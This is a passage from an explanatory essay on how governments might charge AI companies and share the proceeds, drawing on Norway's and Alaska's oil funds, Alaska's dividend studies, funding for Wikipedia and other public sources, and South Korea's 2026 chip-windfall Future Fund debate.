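The comparison with oil is also weak because an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors, so it may never earn the easy income of an oil field. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects the opposite of a curse, with AI raising output and therefore tax revenue, so that governments can afford better public services without higher tax rates. This assumes that governments would choose to spend the money that way, which Drago and Laine doubt.

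One participant in the online discussion thinks that AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying would threaten democracy long before slow economic pressures did. Drago and Laine reply that AI-assisted coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role, though they concede that their essays deal with AI propaganda only in passing. Another participant objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes.

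The intelligence curse is a weak argument against charging AI companies. AI would replace workers with or without a royalty, and a government that had lost its income tax revenue and charged no royalty would have less to spend. The argument does favour charging early, while voters still have the economic power to insist on it.

Many governments would have no AI profits to depend on. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where a foreign company supplies the AI, charges local firms a licence fee and books the profit abroad. About 13% of national output leaves the country every period, and in the long run corporate tax recovers almost none of it. A levy on AI revenue or a tax on the licence fee does collect some of it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) also predicts that AI rents will move easily across borders, and concludes that a country needs a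 capable state to turn them into public assets.

### A curse from the fund itself

A fund can create some of these problems even after the industry that financed it has gone. Like oil income, investment income can make a government careless about spending and less dependent on taxpayers, and the fund's value rises and falls with the stock market.

Norway now pays for about a quarter of its government spending from its fund. According to The Economist (2026), the government took ten times as much cash from the fund in 2025 as in 2008, although this was a smaller share of the fund's value than in 2008. If returns stayed above 6% a year after inflation, Norway could go on cutting taxes and raising spending long after its oil ran out. The Economist calls this way of thinking complacent. Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, so the government still depends on them for revenue.

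Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of companies, so trouble in one industry does it limited damage. Sanders's fund would start with only AI shares, and a crash in AI would reduce both its payments and the government's tax revenue. But even if the fund paid out the full $350 billion a year, the federal government would still have to raise about 94% of its revenue in other ways, mostly from people who work.

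## Saving the money, paying it out or reinvesting it

A government that charged AI companies could save the money in a fund, pay it to residents in cash, or spend it on the public writing, software and archives that models learn from. Norway and Alaska have decades of experience with saving and paying out.

### How much to spend each year

A draw rule sets how much of a fund the government may spend in a year. Norway ties its draw to the fund's expected return after inflation, which the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) puts at 3%. It states that withdrawals in a normal year should be well below 3%, which leaves a reserve for recessions and market crashes. The government assumed a 4% return when the rule began in 2001 and lowered the figure starting with the 2018 budget, according to the ministry's *Fiscal policy in 2026*.

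The Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) puts the draw for 2026 at NOK 579 billion, or 2.7% of the fund. That is roughly NOK 103,000 for each resident, which Norwegians receive as public services and lower taxes instead of cash. The government has proposed spending NOK 608.4 billion of oil money in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

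Alaska's law allows a yearly draw of 5% of the Permanent Fund's average market value over the first five of the last six financial years. Averaging makes the draw slow to react to changes in the fund's value. If a fund that had held steady at $100 billion lost half its value, the draw would stay at $5 billion for a year and then fall by about $500 million a year until it reached $2.5 billion. In the meantime the state would be taking up to a tenth of the remaining fund each year. When markets rise, the average lags below the fund's current value, which is why the latest draw, $3.8 billion, is only 4.1% of the current $91.9 billion.

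The table shows a $100 billion fund that earns 4% a year after inflation. For simplicity, each rate applies to the fund's value at the start of the year, without Alaska's averaging. All sums are in today's money.

| Draw | First year | 20th year | Total over 20 years | Fund after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, as in Norway | $3.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $66 billion | $122 billion |
| 4%, the whole return | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $80 billion | $100 billion |
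| 5%, as in Alaska | $5.0 billion | $4.1 billion | $91 billion | $82 billion |
| Everything at once | $100 billion | Nothing | $100 billion | Nothing |

The 3% draw starts out much smaller than the 5% draw but pays more each year from the 27th year onwards. Its total does not catch up until the 53rd year, so few of the adults who accepted the smaller payments would live to come out ahead. Alaska's managers aim for a return of 5% above inflation, and if they achieve it, a 5% draw leaves the fund intact. Divided among 340 million Americans, the first year's payment would be about $9 each at 3% and $15 at 5%. Paying out the whole fund would give each of them a single payment of $294.

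The IMF (2025) credits Norway's rule with aiming at fairness between generations, but warns that public spending has been rising and tends to grow in good years. It adds that changing the 3% figure would solve only part of the problem, because the fund's returns are volatile.

### Why oil states save

Selling oil exchanges an asset in the ground for cash. If the government spends the cash, later generations get neither. In 1977 the economist John Hartwick showed that a country can keep its consumption steady if it invests the whole rent from an exhaustible resource in other assets.

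Public text does not run out when developers copy it, so this reason for saving does not apply to AI. Saving might also move money from poorer people to richer ones. Suppose the government saves $1,000 for a typical earner, who makes $50,000 a year, and the money grows at 4% a year after inflation to about $2,190 in 20 years. If incomes grow by 2% a year, that earner will make about $74,000 by then, and the saved money will be worth 3% of a year's income, compared with 2% today. If AI pushes income growth to 6%, the earner will make about $160,000 and the saved money will be worth only 1.4% of a year's income, so it would have helped more at the start.

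That argument assumes that the income will last and that most people will share in the growth, and neither is certain. Competition from open models could wipe out developers' profits, and a boom in AI shares or chips can end in a year, so a government would be unwise to promise permanent spending based on one good year. If AI drives down wages while the owners of capital get richer, the typical earner's income will not grow at 6%. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would then serve as insurance, and a public stake in AI companies might too.

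### From oil to cash

Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, has promoted a plan called "oil to cash" for oil states. Under the plan, the government pays some or all of its oil revenue to citizens in equal amounts and then taxes part of it back.

Paying the money out to citizens is meant to give them a reason to watch it. If a country of 10 million people publishes its oil revenue of $5 billion and promises to pay out all of it, each citizen should receive $500. An official who diverts a tenth takes $50 from every citizen, and anyone can compare the payment with the published total. If the $5 billion went to ministries instead, the same theft would be spread over thousands of contracts that few people read.

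The tax serves the same purpose, because people may guard money more closely once they have held it. The political scientist Laura Paler tested a similar idea in an experiment with 1,863 people in Indonesia, published in 2013. She led some of them to think of their district's budget as tax money and others as a windfall. Those led to think of it as tax money were more willing to monitor the local government and act against the politicians in office.

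But a ruler who profits from secret oil money has little reason to adopt such a plan, and citizens who notice a cut cannot always stop it. Alaskans could see exactly how much they lost in 2016, but legislators have still kept the dividend below the formula amount in most years since. Inflation can also reduce the value of a payment without a vote. In 2010 Iran raised its very low fuel prices and used the proceeds to pay most residents about $45 a month each. The payment was fixed in rials, and within a few years it had lost most of its value to inflation.

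### What Alaska's dividend did

Economists have mostly asked whether the dividend makes Alaskans work less. In a 2022 study, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the first payment in 1982. Over the next three decades, the share of people in work was almost the same in both, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, higher in the real Alaska.

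Most studies of individual windfalls find that recipients work a little less. Jones and Marinescu suggest that this happened in Alaska too, but that spending from the state's dividend created enough local jobs to make up for it. Their data fit this explanation: employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops, than in those that sell to the rest of the country. But Alaska is a single state, and it changed in other ways at about the same time. It abolished its income tax in 1980, which could have encouraged people to work and hidden some of the dividend's effect.

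A later study by Mouhcine Guettabi and two co-authors avoids that problem by using changes in the dividend's size from year to year. If a large payment reduces work, Alaskans should work less after a $2,000 dividend than after a $1,000 one. They found that employers wanted more workers after a payment, as Jones and Marinescu had supposed, but that people also wanted to work less. On balance, an extra $1,000 a person reduced work by about 0.8% over the year. The two results are compatible, because an effect that small is hard to detect by comparing one state with an average of others. A small reduction in work is not obviously a loss if, for example, parents use the time to look after their children.

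Alaska's dividend reduces poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans, or 2% to 3% of the population, above the poverty line each year. They recalculated each family's income without the dividend and assumed nothing else would change, so the estimate leaves out any extra work families would have done to replace it. Berman later found that the effect on rural Alaska Natives was substantial but shrinking, and that poverty among their children had risen despite the dividend.

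An equal dividend is a poor way to help the people whom AI harms most. A payment of about $1,000 a year, or $19 a week, covers roughly 6% of the American poverty line for a single person, which is about $16,000. It replaces 2% of the income of a translator who earned $50,000 before losing her clients to AI. Paying it to every American would cost $340 billion a year, and the same sum divided among 10 million people who had lost their jobs would give each of them $34,000.

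### Paying for upkeep

Supporters of reinvestment want AI companies to set aside money for public writing before counting their profit, as a haulage company does for worn-out lorries. Public writing deteriorates when people stop adding to it, as many have on Stack Overflow. Chan and colleagues add that contributors who feel robbed may stop contributing even if their readership doesn't fall.

Maintaining public sources of training data costs little compared with paying a dividend. The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's parent, spends a little under $200 million a year. A 1% charge on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $1 billion, about five times that. Paid out as a dividend, the same $1 billion would give each American about $3.

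Some AI companies already help fund Wikipedia. Wikimedia Enterprise, a business that the Wikimedia Foundation opened in 2021, sells fast, well-organised feeds of Wikipedia's articles to companies that reuse them in bulk. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the others. The business brought in about $8 million in the year to June 2025, more than double the year before, but this was only around 4% of the foundation's revenue, most of which comes from donations. The price it can charge is limited because the articles are free, and companies that don't want the service can take the text without it.

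Public money supports other parts of the commons. Since 2022 Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has paid programmers to maintain open-source software that many products depend on, such as the code that encrypts web traffic. The money comes from the federal budget, so all taxpayers share the cost.

The nearest model for journalism is in Canada, where Google pays news publishers C$100 million a year in return for an exemption from the Online News Act, which would otherwise make it bargain with them over links to their articles. Each publisher's share depends on how many journalists it employs, so, unlike payment by page views, the scheme gives sites no reason to publish worthless text. Meta instead removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and publishers lost both payments from Meta and readers from its platforms.

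Microsoft and OpenAI have funded a project at Harvard's law library that released nearly a million scanned books, most of them old enough to be in the public domain, for anyone to train AI on. Unlike a dividend, this gives the public more material to use, but the donors chose to fund something they needed themselves.

Vincent would build this kind of support into his tax. On Data Leverage he suggests that companies could reduce their bill by contributing to something like Wikimedia Enterprise, or by giving data, model parameters or high-quality code to the public. The size of the credit would matter a great deal. If a company owes $750 million and can subtract all of a $50 million contribution, the contribution costs it nothing extra, and the company decides where $50 million of public money goes. If it can subtract only half, it pays $25 million of its own.

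Grants can pay for servers, moderators and reporters, but they cannot make a programmer post a question in public when a chatbot answers it in seconds. Grants also give whoever awards them some power over what people write, which is especially dangerous for newspapers that report on the government or on AI companies. Canada's rule based on the number of journalists leaves officials less room for favouritism.

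### South Korea's national dividend

South Korea has argued over all these uses in 2026. The AI boom in memory chips has raised tax revenue from Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix far above its usual level. On May 11, Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, proposed on Facebook that the country return part of this revenue to citizens as a "national dividend". AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* reports that Norway's oil fund inspired him.

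Kim wrote that the gains came from "an industrial foundation built by the entire nation" over half a century, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office on Kim Yongbeom's National Dividend Proposal*. His justification did not mention training data. He proposed no new tax and wrote that the dividend was unrealistic without excess tax revenue. The uses he listed included start-up money for young people, a basic income in rural areas, support for artists, higher pensions and accounts for AI training, with debt repayment and a sovereign wealth fund as alternatives. Despite its name, the plan was closer to a spending programme than to Alaska's yearly payment.

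The next day the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, fell by as much as 5.1% and closed down 2.3%. Bloomberg linked the fall to investors' confusion over whether he wanted a tax on profits. Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom's "AI National Dividend" the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* doubts this. He had posted the night before, yet the index opened 1.7% higher, and Samsung and SK Hynix reached record prices before the market began to fall at about 10 a.m. Foreign investors were taking profits after a long rally, and traders were also nervous about American inflation figures and the Middle East. The post may have added to the fall, but the timing suggests it was probably not the only cause.

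The leader of the opposition People Power Party compared the idea to communism. Lee Byung-tae, vice-chair of the president's committee on regulation, told the Korean news agency Newspim that it violated shareholders' rights. That objection would apply to Sanders's levy on shares, but it is weak against a plan to spend taxes that companies already owe. The presidential office called the post a personal opinion unrelated to any internal review. But on May 13, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), President Lee Jae-myung wrote that his policy chief had been describing a plan under government review to distribute excess tax revenue, and called reports of a dividend from company profits fake news.

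By August the government had settled on a fund that would save tax revenue above a benchmark based on average growth over the past ten years, and spend part of it on young people, regional development and AI, according to Business Standard's *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment* (2026). For example, if receipts last year were 300 trillion won and the ten-year average growth was 5%, the benchmark would be 315 trillion. If the government then collected 400 trillion, the extra 85 trillion could go into the fund. In weak years the savings would cover revenue shortfalls.

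The People Power Party wanted to repay government debt instead. Parliament passed a compromise on December 2, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The compromise creates the Future Fund, allows its surplus to be used to redeem government bonds, and lets the government change the fund's spending by up to 20% without parliament's approval. The government had asked for 30%. The fund should start with 201.5 trillion won, or about $152 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

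The proposal for a cash dividend returned two days before the vote. Kim Min-seok, who leads the ruling Democratic Party, called for a "K-Bonus" because household incomes had fallen by 2.1% after inflation in the third quarter, despite the chip boom. Some analysts suggested using 20% of the fund's planned spending, which would give each person about 150,000 won, or $114. A fiscal researcher replied that the 20% rule covers only existing programmes, so a dividend would need a supplementary budget (Kim, 2026, *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*). The opposition called the bonus a bid for votes and warned that it would feed inflation while the central bank was raising interest rates. The government had made no payment by early December.

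Under Norway's 3% rule, the Future Fund could pay out about 6 trillion won a year, or roughly 117,000 won a person, for as long as it earned 3% after inflation. The payment per person would be not far below the one-off K-Bonus. The government instead plans to spend 38.97 trillion won next year, about a fifth of the fund. At that rate the money would last little more than five years without new windfalls, so the Future Fund works more like a multi-year budget than like Norway's fund.

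### Which use fits which reason

If the public owns the data, everyone should benefit equally, and either a dividend or a fund would achieve that. A fund also benefits later generations, who have as good a claim to Wikipedia as people alive now. The same reasoning applies to Kim Yong-beom's argument about a national industrial base, though South Korea has so far put the money into programmes for particular groups.

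If the payments are meant as compensation, they should go to a narrower group. Developers would owe money for copying to the people who wrote the text, and money for lost jobs to the translators and illustrators who lost them. An equal dividend would give the same amount to a dentist who still has plenty of patients. Saving the money until 2046 would help displaced workers least, because they need it now.

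If the aim is to maintain the sources AI is trained on, the money should be paid as grants, and the amount should depend on what it costs to keep people writing, coding and archiving, however large AI profits become. The case for upkeep can be made without proving that the public owns the data or that text earns a rent. Grants are also less unfair between countries, because a novelist in Lyon who would receive nothing from an American dividend could still use a better-maintained Wikipedia.

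A government with several of these reasons would have to rank them. Upkeep comes first by the haulage company's accounting, because only what is left after replacing worn-out assets is income the owners can safely spend. If AI revenue were $5 billion, spending $1 billion of it on grants would reduce an American dividend from about $15 a person to about $12.
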